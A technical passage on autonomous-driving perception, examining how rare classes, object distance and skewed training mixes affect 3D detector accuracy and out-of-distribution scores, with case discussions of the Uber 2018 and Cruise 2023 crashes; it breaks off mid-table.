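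Late fusion can't recover an object that the lidar detector missed. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023) explains that the method only filters lidar detections, so it suits detectors that find most objects but also report many false ones. In one of Peri's examples, the combined system missed heavily hidden cars that the camera detector found but the lidar detector did not. In another, the lidar detector labelled a police officer as an adult, the camera detector labelled the officer as a construction worker, and the combined system still gave the wrong class.

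A rare class can score low because its objects vary in shape or are small, as well as because it has few training examples. FOMO-3D scores 36.6% on construction vehicles and 80.2% on motorcycles, although both are medium-frequency classes. Construction vehicles range from small diggers to cranes, so a similar number of examples covers less of their variety.

A cleaner test would remove examples of one class, retrain the same detector and measure the drop in accuracy. In the closest experiment here, Peri instead added a second set of labelled driving images to the training data of the camera detector used in late fusion, and accuracy on rare classes rose by 4.2 points. This supports the view that the detector lacked data, but the extra images included more examples of every class, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of class proportions.

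Scores for the rarest classes can also be based on very few objects. In their tests on Lyft, another driving dataset, Lee and colleagues left out emergency vehicles and animals because the validation data contain only one distinct emergency vehicle and two animals, each in a series of almost identical frames. A score for emergency vehicles would have measured only how well a detector recognises that one vehicle.

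### CODA and its 12.8%

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested detectors on 1,500 road scenes from KITTI, nuScenes and ONCE, which contain 5,937 unusual objects such as dogs, pushchairs and traffic cones. The detectors had been trained on three other driving datasets. The best one had a recall of 12.8% on the unusual objects, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for the fit of the box, compared with 40.4% on ordinary scenes from its own dataset. With the usual overlap threshold of 0.5, it found 23.2% of the unusual objects.

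That figure is weaker evidence about rare classes than it seems. Over 90% of the objects belong to classes outside the common set that Li and colleagues defined, and some of the detectors had no label for any of them. In this report's terms, those are mostly new classes rather than rare ones. The test scenes also came from different cities and cameras than the training data. For the 1,057 scenes from ONCE, the selection software removed objects that an existing detector had recognised as common ones. This was a sensible way to find hard cases, but it selected for objects that detectors miss.

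The same detector's recall was 27.5% on CODA's pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, so it also struggled with unusual examples of classes it had learned. Among the training datasets, BDD100K gave the best results on unfamiliar objects. Li and colleagues attribute this to its larger set of labelled classes, but the datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove this explanation.

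### What web-trained models add, and where they fail

FOMO-3D offers the most direct evidence that vision-language models narrow the accuracy gap between common and rare classes. Yang and colleagues replaced the vision-language model OWL with a conventional detector trained on nuImages, whose class mix resembles that of nuScenes. Accuracy on rare classes fell from 27.6% to 12.2%, while accuracy on common ones stayed at about 80%. They attribute the difference to OWL's training on web data. The two camera models also differ in design, which may have contributed to the drop. However, accuracy fell on the classes with fewer examples, as one would expect if data were the main cause.

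FOMO-3D also helped on Waabi's own motorway recordings, where pedestrians are rare. It scored 68.7% on people, compared with 58.4% for a lidar-only version. For vehicles, which are common there, the gain was half a percentage point. *SemLT3D* (2026) applies a related idea to camera-only detection by training a 3D detector to match features from CLIP, another model trained on images and text.

FOMO-3D is too slow to run in a moving car. Yang and colleagues suggest using it to label recordings and training smaller models to imitate it for use on the road. It also scored lower than late fusion on "pushable-pullable" objects, which include shopping trolleys and rubbish bins (50.0% against 58.1%).

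Some failures come from differences over what a class name covers and have little to do with rarity. In nuImages, annotators label a lorry's cab and trailer as separate objects, and they include the rider in a bicycle's box. A web-trained model may have seen thousands of lorries, but it tends to draw one box round the whole lorry and leave the cyclist out of the bicycle's box. Peri found that GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, made confident but wrong predictions of "debris".

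A few examples can correct such mismatches, and Peri tested this on nuImages. The best of the standard models tested scored 17.0% across all classes when given only class names and 21.4% when also given ten labelled examples of each class. The winners of a 2024 competition on the same task reached 45.4%. Accuracy on pushchairs was 13.1% with five randomly chosen examples, many of them small, blurred or partly hidden, and 18.5% with five clear ones. For a rare class, a few clear views may help more than a larger number of distant ones.

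### Two road events with unusual objects

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It then classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

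A person pushing a bicycle is plausibly a rare case in training data, and the changing labels resemble the wrong-class error described above. However, the board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors, and did not name training data as the cause. The system had detected an object early, and the record supports the narrower point that a tracker that kept the pedestrian's path through each change of label would have given the planner more information.

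In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 driverless vehicles because versions released before November 2024 were more likely to hit chains, gates and similar barriers. A chain across an entrance is thin and returns few laser points, and such barriers are probably scarce in most recordings. But it is unclear from the recall's description of the defect whether the perception system missed the barriers or the planner mishandled barriers it had detected, so the recall isn't evidence that too few training examples caused the collisions.

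## Why detection reliability changes with distance

A faraway object gives the detector few pixels or laser points. A very close one usually gives it plenty, but it may look unlike almost anything in the training data, and part of it may be outside the image. A pedestrian 4 m away, for example, appears unusually large. Class imbalance can't explain why a system fails on a pedestrian at that distance, because pedestrians are among the most common objects in driving data.

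### Size in the image

For an ordinary camera lens,

image height = focal length × object height / distance,

where the focal length and the image height are in pixels. With a focal length of 900 pixels, a pedestrian 1.75 m tall is about 20 pixels tall at 80 m, 158 at 10 m and 315 at 5 m.

Her height in the image changes fastest close to the camera. When she moves from 80 m to 79 m away, it grows by a quarter of a pixel, or 1.3%. When she moves from 5 m to 4 m away, it grows by 79 pixels, or 25%. Ten training examples spread over the farther metre are almost identical in size, while ten spread over the nearer metre differ in steps of about 8 pixels. A dataset with the same number of examples in every metre would therefore have much larger gaps between sizes close up, and real datasets often have fewer examples there.

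At close range, the edge of the image also cuts people off. Suppose the camera is 1.5 m above the road and points at the horizon. If its image is 900 pixels tall, a pedestrian's feet leave the picture when she is 3 m away. If the image is only 375 pixels tall, as in KITTI, they leave it at 7.2 m, and at 4 m everything below mid-thigh is missing. The viewing angle also becomes steeper. For the head of a child 1 m tall, it increases from about 1° below horizontal at 20 m to 18° at 1.5 m.

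A lidar sends out beams at fixed angles, so the number of points on an object falls with the square of the distance. If the beams are 0.2° apart in both directions, a pedestrian 0.5 m wide returns about 700 points at 10 m and 11 at 80 m. A lidar can also miss parts of very close objects. The lowest beam of the main lidar on ZOD's cars points 25° below horizontal. If the lidar is mounted 2 m above the road, that beam is 1.1 m above the ground at a distance of 2 m and would pass over a small child. *TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026), a dataset recorded from a lorry on American roads, used three short-range lidars to cover blind spots and objects very close to the vehicle.

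### How a detector handles different sizes

Many image detectors convert the image into several grids, called feature levels, and use the finer grids to detect small objects and the coarser ones to detect large objects. One common scheme doubles the size limit from each level to the next, for example at 64, 128, 256 and 512 pixels. The table shows which pedestrians each level would handle with the camera above. It also gives each level's share of the examples if pedestrians were spread evenly out to 80 m, either along a road or over an open area.

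| Height in image | Distance | Share, along a road | Share, over an area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 64 pixels | 24.6–80 m | 69% | 91% |
| 64–128 pixels | 12.3–24.6 m | 15% | 7% |
| 128–256 pixels | 6.2–12.3 m | 8% | 1.8% |
| 256–512 pixels | 3.1–6.2 m | 4% | 0.4% |
| Over 512 pixels | Under 3.1 m | 4% | 0.1% |

In a dataset of 10,000 pedestrians spread over an area, the level that handles objects of 256 to 512 pixels would learn from about 44 of them. Almost every other position it processes in training is background or another class, so it acquires the same kind of offset against pedestrians that a detector has against a rare class. Nearby cars provide some training on objects that appear large in the image, but not on people who do. Some designs reduce the problem by sharing the final layers across all levels, so that the coarse levels benefit from what the fine ones have learned.

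Other detectors use anchors, which are template boxes of fixed sizes and shapes. During training, the detector typically learns from an object only if an anchor overlaps it enough. If the tallest pedestrian-shaped anchor is 200 pixels tall, its intersection over union with a pedestrian 315 pixels tall is at best (200/315)², or 0.40. With a matching threshold of 0.5, the detector would learn nothing from this pedestrian despite her correct label. Poorly chosen anchors can therefore keep a detector from learning from close-range examples, even when the dataset contains enough of them.

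### Accuracy by distance

Alibeigi and colleagues trained CenterPoint, the lidar detector from the previous section, on ZOD and measured its mean average precision in four distance bands. It scored 33% within 50 m, 19% from 50 to 100 m, 6% from 100 to 150 m and 1% from 150 to 250 m. They note that the quality and completeness of their 3D labels decline at long range, so some of the drop may come from faulty labels in the training and test data.

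Ghilotti and colleagues made similar measurements for motorway driving, where distance matters more because a fully loaded lorry at 120 km/h needs 150 to 200 m to stop. They trained every detector below on their own data, which has 3D labels out to 400 m and 2D boxes out to 1,000 m. The figures are again mean average precision.

| Detector | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m | Beyond 250 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
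| DINO, flat boxes from camera images | 63.9% | 54.6% | 43.2% | 15.3% |
| YOLO11x, flat boxes from camera images | 36.3% | 29.4% | 8.2% | 2.0% |
| Far3D, 3D boxes from cameras | 35.5% | 11.1% | 0.3% | not reported |
| TransFusion-L, 3D boxes from lidar | 30.1% | 22.3% | 22.3% | not reported |
| BEVFusion, 3D boxes from both | 32.3% | 22.8% | 22.7% | not reported |

Far3D is the best of the three 3D detectors within 50 m but practically useless beyond 150 m. Distant objects are still visible in the images, since DINO finds many of them at that range. But a camera-based 3D detector must also estimate each object's distance, and these estimates become very inaccurate far from the car. The best single-camera depth software that Ghilotti and colleagues tested was off by an average of 2.7 m within 50 m and about 28 m between 150 and 250 m. A predicted box 28 m from the real object does not count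 as a detection.

Some of the remaining loss arises because the researchers had to shrink the images to a third of their width and height to fit the models into memory. This removed detail that more training examples would not restore, and it made objects appear as small as they would at three times the distance. On a TruckDrive camera with a 53° field of view, a pedestrian at 200 m is about 34 pixels tall in the full image and 11 in the reduced one.

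On TruckDrive, the two lidar-based detectors do as well at 150 to 250 m as at 50 to 150 m, unlike CenterPoint on ZOD. TruckDrive's seven long-range lidars measure out to 400 m, but the dataset also has many more labels for distant objects. The detectors and classes differ too, so it's unclear from this comparison whether better sensors or more examples made the difference.

The nearest band in both studies spans 50 m. With the camera described above, a pedestrian in that band can appear from 32 pixels tall to taller than the image. If a detector missed every pedestrian within 5 m, the score for the whole band might hardly change.

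### Confidence by distance

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, measured detection more finely by driving a car towards a red saloon and a dummy pedestrian on a test track in Virginia. They took 1,231 images at distances from 4 to 250 m and ran five detectors on them. The detectors were trained on general photographs, with no further training on the track data. For each image, they multiplied the predicted box's intersection over union by its confidence score, so a detection scores high only if the box is well placed and its confidence is high.

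These scores fall with distance, and they also fluctuate. The researchers fitted a smooth curve for the average score at each distance. They then split the range wherever the amount of fluctuation changed, and estimated the standard deviation in each part. The perception characteristics distance is the farthest distance *x* at which

P(score at *x* > *y*) > *p*,

where the user chooses *y* and *p*. Suppose the average score at 60 m is 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2. On a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding 0.5 is then 69%. That is enough if *p* is 0.5 and too low if *p* is 0.9. Averaging the distance over a range of both thresholds gives one figure per detector and condition. These are the results for the car:

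| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night with streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 105 m | 57 m | 4 m | 5 m |
| Grounding DINO | 93 m | 87 m | 30 m | 34 m |
| GLIP | 60 m | 43 m | 37 m | 34 m |

Deformable DETR has the longest range on a clear day and the shortest at night, so a developer who tested only in daylight would choose the wrong model for night driving. For the dummy pedestrian on a clear day, the five detectors reached only 14 to 27 m. The models were not trained for the task, so these ranges are not the limits of any production system. The study has no clear-night test, so it can't separate the effect of rain from that of darkness. It also reports the rainfall inconsistently, as 64 mm an hour in one place and as 20 and 40 mm in another.

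The measure has a more serious weakness for close-range safety. It reports the farthest distance that meets the condition, even if nearer distances do not. A detector that worked at 50 m and failed at 4 m would still score 50 m.

### What is known about close range

The same study reports some close-range results by size in pixels rather than by distance. On a clear day, three of the five detectors did worse on large images of the pedestrian than on medium ones. GLIP detected 98% of the medium images but 80% of the large ones. The rate dropped from 92% to 80% for DyHead and from 88% to 80% for Deformable DETR. The other two detectors did better on the large images.

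The percentages fit a sample of 48 medium images and 15 large ones. If the images were evenly spaced along the approach, the 15 large ones would come from roughly the last 11 m. GLIP therefore missed one dummy in three images from one approach, which is too few to establish a pattern. The dummy also stood one lane to the side, so the edge of the frame may have cut it off in the nearest images.

Surround-view systems use very wide fisheye lenses to cover the first few metres around a car. An ordinary lens places a point at a distance from the image centre proportional to the tangent of its angle from the lens axis, which becomes infinite at 90°. A typical fisheye lens makes that distance roughly proportional to the angle itself, so it can capture a 180° view, but straight lines look curved near the edges of the image. A person standing beside the car may therefore appear tilted or curved,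 and training examples from ordinary front cameras don't include this distortion.

Published accuracy by distance for these cameras is much harder to find than long-range results. Alibeigi and colleagues report the accuracy of image detectors by object size for ZOD's front camera, which has a fisheye lens with a 120° view. YOLOv7 scored about 14% on small objects, 36% on medium ones and 47% on large ones. At full resolution, "large" would include almost any fully visible pedestrian nearer than about 20 m, so the 47% score is weak evidence of how well the detector finds people beside the bumper.

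### Too little signal or too few examples

Low accuracy in a distance band can mean that the sensor recorded too little of the object, or that training included too few objects like it. Lack of signal is more likely to be the problem far away, and lack of examples close up. However, cropped images and lidar blind spots also remove signal at close range, and many datasets have few distant labels. Both causes usually vary with distance, so a curve of accuracy against distance can't separate them.

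An experiment could separate the effect of the number of training examples from the limits of the signal and the model by keeping the sensor, the model and the test images fixed and changing only the number of training examples in each distance band. A developer might train the same detector with 1,000 different pedestrians within 10 m, then with 300, 100 and 30, replacing those removed with pedestrians from well-covered distances to keep the total constant. If recall within 10 m fell while recall elsewhere stayed the same, the number of examples would be the cause. If doubling the examples beyond 150 m did not improve recall there, the limit would probably lie in the signal or the model.

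For this experiment, the developer has to remove whole frames rather than only the pedestrian labels, because unlabeled pedestrians would count as background. The developer also has to count distinct people, not bounding boxes.

None of the studies described here included this experiment, and there appears to be no published version for road scenes, though three results come close.

Ghilotti and colleagues tested software that marks moving objects in lidar scans, first as trained on KITTI and then after training on TruckDrive. The overlap between the software's output and the correct labels rose from 18.5% to 32.1% within 50 m and from 0.4% to 5.6% between 150 and 250 m. Performance improved at both distances but remained very poor at long range. The two datasets also come from different sensors and countries, so the improvement can't be attributed to the number of examples alone.

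In *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection*, Kassem Sbeyti and Klein (2026) trained a detector on a tenth of KITTI's training images. Overall accuracy was 30.3%, compared with 53.5% for the full set, and accuracy on small objects was 7.1%, compared with 19.7%. The sensor stayed the same, but the smaller set had fewer examples at every distance.

Their main experiment is more informative because it keeps the images and labels fixed and changes only how much weight objects at different distances get in training.

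### Weighting the loss by distance

Kassem Sbeyti and Klein start from the assumption that the visual information about an object falls with the square of its distance *d*. They also assume that the training loss for an object becomes more erratic as the information falls. Together these give

variance of the loss = *a* × *d*² + *b*,

where *a* and *b* are constants. Earlier experiments had found that networks learn consistent examples first and keep forgetting erratic ones. If training then stops after a fixed time, the detector will have learned distant objects less well than near ones.

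Their simpler remedy multiplies each object's loss by

w = 1 + α × e^d,

where *d* is now a relative depth from 0 for the nearest point to 1 for the farthest. With α = 1, the weight rises from 2 to 3.7. The stronger remedy divides each image into a near part and a far part and gives the far part five times the weight. Software estimates the depth from the image, so neither method needs another sensor or a change to the detector. The table gives accuracy on KITTI, with objects sorted by their area in the image.

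| Detector and training | All objects | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet, ordinary training | 53.5% | 19.7% | 72.6% |
| EfficientDet, gradual weights | 54.7% | 23.7% | 73.3% |
| EfficientDet, near and far parts | 55.1% | 28.4% | 71.3% |
| YOLOv11, ordinary training | 48.4% | 31.0% | 52.9% |
| YOLOv11, gradual weights | 49.4% | 33.3% | 53.8% |
| YOLOv11, near and far parts | 47.4% | 34.4% | 49.9% |

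EfficientDet gained almost nine points on small objects from the same images and labels, so at least that part of its weakness came from ordinary training not making full use of the information in them. The stronger weighting also lowered YOLOv11's score on large objects by three points, which suggests that a detector gets worse at near objects when they have a smaller share of the training signal. Too few near examples could plausibly have the same effect, although the experiment didn't change their number.

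Kassem Sbeyti and Klein use "far" in an unusual sense because they measure relative depth instead of metres. Their depth software outputs inverse depth, which is large for near points and approaches zero for the sky. They rescale it to run from 0 to 1 and subtract the result from 1. If the nearest visible surface is 4 m away, a relative depth of 0.5 corresponds to 8 m and 0.8 to 20 m. This may be why they describe KITTI's objects as concentrated far away, at depths of 0.8 to 0.9, although the dataset leans towards close objects when distance is measured in metres.

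A developer worried about close range could reverse the weights to emphasise near objects. In their trials, Kassem Sbeyti and Klein found that the method needed more weight on the far part, but they judged it by average accuracy over all objects and did not examine the first few metres. Weighting also can't help when a combination has no examples, such as cyclists within 10 m in the earlier invented dataset.

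### Thresholds and separate models

Even when a detector finds a distant object, it tends to give it a low confidence score. In one KITTI example, Kassem Sbeyti and Klein show correctly detected pedestrians with scores between 0.53 and 0.66, which a fixed threshold of 0.70 would discard. They therefore let the threshold vary with distance. The rule is to keep a detection if

P(true) / P(false) ≥ cost of a false detection / cost of a missed one,

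with both probabilities estimated from validation data for that score and distance. If missing an object is four times as costly as reporting a false one, the software should keep any detection with at least a 20% chance of being real.

A smooth threshold curve was fitted to increase correct detections while limiting false ones. For EfficientDet on the KITTI images used for fitting, the curve added 1,427 correct detections and removed 21 counted as false, summed over nine starting thresholds. On new images it added 1,681 correct detections and 820 counted as false, though some of those may be real objects without labels. With a starting threshold of 0.70, it lost 257 correct detections. Lowering the threshold also can't recover objects that the detector scored near zero, and those misses were most frequent at the far end of the depth scale.

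The rule assumes that the harm from a miss and the harm from a false alarm don't change with distance, but for a braking system a miss is worse at short range. A pedestrian missed at 5 m leaves no time for another detection, while one missed at 80 m may be detected in the next frame. That would justify a lower threshold at short range even if the scores there were perfectly accurate.

Another approach is to train separate models for near and far objects. Many 3D detectors divide the area around the vehicle into a grid, and extending that grid from 50 m to 250 m with the same cell size takes 25 times as many cells. Larger cells save memory but lose detail. When Ghilotti and colleagues adapted a complete driving model to a 250 m square, each cell in its 200 by 200 grid was 1.25 m wide, wider than a pedestrian. Separate models can use small cells nearby and large ones far away. *An Empirical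 Analysis of Range for 3D Object Detection* (Peri, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that combining lidar detectors in this way raised Argoverse 2's combined detection score by 3.2%.

Using separate models for different distances also divides the training data between them. A close-range model trained only on close-range examples would have the least data, so it makes sense to train it on all distances first and then fine-tune it on near objects. Developers also have to check the boundary where an object passes from one model to the other, because either could miss it there.

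### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 6 m while trying to pull over.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles the following month. In its recall report, it told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that the defect was in the collision detection subsystem, which could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have remained stationary. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for the boards of Cruise and General Motors, and its *Report to the Boards of Directors* (2024) includes a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the system had wrongly identified the crash as a side impact. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and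 lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The system briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track her.

Legs beside a wheel, seen through a wide-angle lens, are an extreme case of the cropping and unusual viewing angles described above, and few recordings are likely to contain anything similar. But neither document identifies training data as the cause, and nobody can tell whether more such views would have helped without knowing how many Cruise's data contained. A rule that kept the car stationary after any serious impact until someone had checked it would have prevented the dragging, even if the detector had never found her legs.

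## How out-of-distribution scores depend on the training mix

The OOD detector can discard the object detector's correct detection of a pedestrian 4 m away. The pedestrian's unfamiliarity score depends on both her appearance and how many similar examples the training data contain. Some OOD detectors measure how badly a network reconstructs the image. Others measure how unsure a classifier is or how far an object lies from the known classes. Developers can also train a classifier on examples of unknown objects. Skewed training data distort each approach differently. In the formulas below, a higher score means a less familiar input.

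### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. It learns from images alone, without labels. The score is the average squared difference between the *d* pixel values *x* and the rebuilt values *x̂*:

score = (1/d) × [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (x_d − x̂_d)²].

SMIRK, the emergency brake from the opening example, uses an autoencoder. This network is expected to learn to compress only familiar images and therefore to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly.

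Rare but legitimate images can get high scores because the short list has limited room. The simplest autoencoders are linear, which means they only multiply and add. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, recall that a well-trained linear autoencoder keeps the patterns that vary most across the whole training set. Suppose it has room for one more pattern. Pattern A has a variance of 3 in every image. Pattern B has a variance of 100 in close-range images and is absent from the others. If 2% of the images are close-range, B's variance over the dataset is only 2, so the autoencoder keeps A. Every close-range image then has an average squared error of 100 from the missing pattern. If the share of close-range images rises above 3%, the autoencoder keeps B instead, and the average squared error from the missing pattern is 3 in every image.

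More training wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. According to *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025), the error should ideally rise as the probability density of the training data falls. That is useful for finding unusual events, but an emergency braking system that used this ideal score would still rate a pedestrian at 4 m as unfamiliar if the data contained few people at that distance.

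Autoencoders can also make the opposite error and rebuild some unknown inputs very well. Suppose all the training points lie on a diagonal line between (0, 0) and (1, 1). A linear autoencoder can store each point as a position along the line. It then rebuilds (1000, 1000) perfectly and gives it a score of 0, although that point is far from all the training data. The point (0.5, 0.7) is much closer to the data but slightly off the line, so the autoencoder rebuilds it as (0.6, 0.6) and gives it a higher score of 0.01. Bouman and Heskes prove that any linear autoencoder that compresses its input to a shorter list of numbers can rebuild points arbitrarily far from its training data. They also give a simple example with a non-linear autoencoder.

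Similar failures occur with images. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (2021) shows that an autoencoder trained on MNIST's handwritten digits could also reconstruct plain black images and fragments of digits. Plain images contain little detail for the network to get wrong. On a road, the blank side of an overturned lorry might therefore get a lower out-of-distribution score than a pedestrian in a patterned coat, although these experiments didn't test road scenes.

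A longer list would help the network rebuild rare images, but also unknown ones. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, trained autoencoders on one digit at a time and treated the other nine as unknown. When the known digit was 2, AUROC was 0.90 with a list of four numbers and 0.65 with 798. They then added a measure of the compressed image's distance from the average training image, which raised AUROC for eight of the ten digits but lowered it from 0.92 to 0.80 for the digit 5. The added distance can catch unknown images that the network rebuilds well, but it is less likely to help with rare legitimate images, which may also lie far from the average.

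### Softmax confidence and energy

A classifier turns its logits *f* into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K)).

A simple unfamiliarity score is 1 minus the largest of these probabilities. It needs no extra network, but the class-frequency offset described earlier affects it too. The table shows the effect of that offset on a classifier whose only classes are adult and child. "Evidence" again means how much more typical an image is of one class than of the other.

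| Image | Evidence, child to adult | Score after training on equal numbers | Score after training on 200 adults per child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 200 to 1 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Unknown object | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

With equal numbers of adults and children in the training data, the monitor would accept the child and could reject the unknown object. With 200 adults per child, the two scores swap. The evidence for the child only cancels the offset, so the classifier assigns 50% probability to each class. The unknown object gives no evidence either way, so the offset alone makes the classifier assign 99.5% probability to adult. Real networks have more classes and less accurate probabilities, but Miao, Pang and colleagues (2023) describe the same two errors in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning*.

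When an object detector gives a rare object a low confidence score, it may drop the object's box. If it keeps the box, a monitor based on confidence may still reject that detection.

Energy uses the logits without converting them into probabilities:

energy = −T × ln(e^(f₁/T) + … + e^(f_K/T)),

where *T* is a constant. Large logits give low energy, which means a familiar input. If the logits matched the frequency of each kind of image in the training data, then with *T* = 1 a typical child would have an energy ln 200, or 5.3, higher than an equally typical adult. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities or the loss. Developers therefore have to measure how energy varies with class frequency in their own model.

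Differences between images that leave the logits unchanged also have no effect on either score. Peng, Chen and Gu (2026), in *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, measured this variation in several image classifiers and found that rare classes often had more of it than common ones. A monitor can use this variation if it examines the features from which the classifier calculates its logits.

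### Distance to class means

Such a monitor can measure how far an object's features lie from those of each known class. The usual measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where *z* is the list of features, μ is the class mean and Σ is the covariance, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. If the features are unrelated, one divides each feature's distance from the mean by its standard deviation, squares the result and adds up the squares. The OOD detector uses the smallest D² over all classes as its score. To calculate the means and covariances, it needs labelled training examples.

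With a separate covariance for each class, the distance depends heavily on the number of examples. Suppose there are 64 features that follow a normal distribution, and the developer estimates μ and Σ from *n* independent examples. The expected squared distance of a new member from its own class is

(1 + 1/n) × (n − 1)/(n − 66) × 64.

The factor 1 + 1/n comes from error in the estimated mean, but error in the estimated covariance has a much larger effect. A small sample makes the class look too narrow in some directions, so normal variation in those directions produces a large distance.

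| Training examples in the class | Expected D² of a new member |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 69 |
| 200 | 96 |
| 100 | 188 |
| 70 | 1,120 |

A new member of a class with 100 examples therefore gets an out-of-distribution score nearly three times as high as a new member of a class with 10,000, even if both classes vary by the same amount. A threshold of 84 would accept about 95% of new members of the larger class but reject more than 99% of new members of the smaller one, apart from any that lie close to another class.

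A developer who checks only the training examples will not notice this. The average squared distance of those examples is 64 × (n − 1)/n, or about 63 for the class with 100 examples, because the mean and covariance come from those same examples. The developer has to use separate recordings and count distinct objects instead of boxes.

With 64 examples or fewer, the formula for D² no longer works. As Peng and colleagues point out, *n* examples can vary in at most *n* − 1 directions, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. Many networks use more than 64 features. With 512, even the 503 wheelchair boxes in nuScenes would be too few.

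Software can work around this by ignoring directions in which the examples show no variation, but it may then accept an unknown object that differs from the class only in those directions. It can instead add a small constant variance λ in every direction. If λ is too small, ordinary differences between members of the rare class produce very large distances, and if it is too large, unknown objects appear close to the class.

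### What a shared covariance fixes

The usual remedy is to keep a separate mean for each class but estimate one covariance from all classes together. If the whole dataset is large, the expected distance becomes about 64 × (1 + 1/n), where n is the number of examples in the class. The distance is then about 65 for a class with 100 examples and 77 for one with five, so most of the penalty for small classes disappears.

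Using a shared covariance still means assuming that every class varies by the same amount. Suppose a rare class, such as wheelchair users, has twice the shared variance in every direction. With 100 examples, the expected distance of a new member is about 129. Common classes dominate the shared covariance, so adding examples of wheelchair users would barely lower this figure unless there were enough of them to change the covariance.

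Peng and colleagues found that the feature lists of rare classes, measured as vectors, were typically 1.13 to 1.49 times as long as those of common classes, so they divided each list by its length before measuring distances. The table shows their results for an ordinary classifier whose training corrected for class frequency. CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 are collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes. "LT" (long-tailed) marks versions with a few common classes and many rare ones.

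| Features | Covariance | AUROC, CIFAR10-LT | AUROC, CIFAR100-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original length | Separate for each class | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Original length | Shared | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Equal length | Separate for each class | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Equal length | Shared | 0.86 | 0.78 |

Sharing the covariance made little difference until the researchers also removed the differences in length. The combination scored slightly higher than energy on CIFAR10-LT (0.86 against 0.85) and beat it by more on CIFAR100-LT (0.78 against 0.73). The same classifier reached only 0.63 on ImageNet-100-LT, a set of larger photographs. The corrections help, but a better distance formula can't fully make up for poor features.

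Neither correction is designed for rare situations within a common class, such as pedestrians at close range. Suppose close-range pedestrians differ from other pedestrians in one direction, by 10 times the standard deviation within each group. They shift the class mean towards their own and widen the covariance only in proportion to their share. If they make up 10% of the pedestrians, their expected squared distance is about 71, against an average of 64 for the whole class. At a share of 2% it is 96, and at 0.1% it is 155. Here the score depends directly on the training mix, so collecting ten times as much data in the same proportions wouldn't change it.

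A developer could give close-range pedestrians their own mean. This needs fairly few examples if the covariance is shared. Estimating this mean from 30 independent pedestrians adds only about 3% to the expected distance, provided that those 30 represent the variety the car will meet. But the developer must first know that how close a pedestrian is matters, since the class label "pedestrian" doesn't show this.

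### Training with auxiliary outliers

Outlier exposure trains the classifier on a second collection of images that belong to none of the known classes. The training loss is

L = average of −ln p_y over known images + λ × average of −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_K)/K over outliers,

where *p_y* is the probability of the correct class and λ sets the weight of the outliers. The second term is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. After training, the monitor can use softmax confidence or energy as before.

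Outliers that look like a known class can make the monitor rate that class as unfamiliar, especially if the class is rare. Suppose a ten-class model can't distinguish one known lorry from nine outliers, and each image has equal weight. The target probability for "lorry" is 1 for the lorry and 0.1 for each outlier. The loss is lowest when the model predicts the average of these targets, (1 + 9 × 0.1)/10, or 0.19. With 100 lorries and the same nine outliers, the best prediction is 0.93. The monitor would therefore rate the same lorry as very unfamiliar in the first case and familiar in the second.

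Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, plotted the features of a model trained with outlier exposure on CIFAR10-LT. Unknown images overlapped heavily with rare classes such as horses and ships, but not with common ones such as aeroplanes. The researchers suggest that the model gives low confidence to rare classes because it has seen few examples of them.

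Miao and colleagues add an "outlier" class to the classifier, which gives an unfamiliarity score directly. The outliers' weight in training shifts this score. The rarest class in CIFAR10-LT has 0.4% of the known images, so if the outliers together have the same weight as all known images, they outweigh that class by about 250 to 1. Miao and colleagues therefore adjust the logits to account for both the class imbalance and the outlier class.

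The choice of outliers also affects the scores. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an unlabelled outlier collection may contain members of known classes. A large collection of web photographs will almost certainly include wheelchairs and pushchairs. If a car developer trained the monitor on such a collection without removing those images, the monitor would learn to reject people the car has to handle.

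### One threshold can hide the harm

After choosing a score, a developer has to set a threshold, often a single one that rejects 5% of all known objects. Suppose the test data contain 10,000 known objects, with 200 (2%) at close range.

| | Objects | Rejected | Share rejected |
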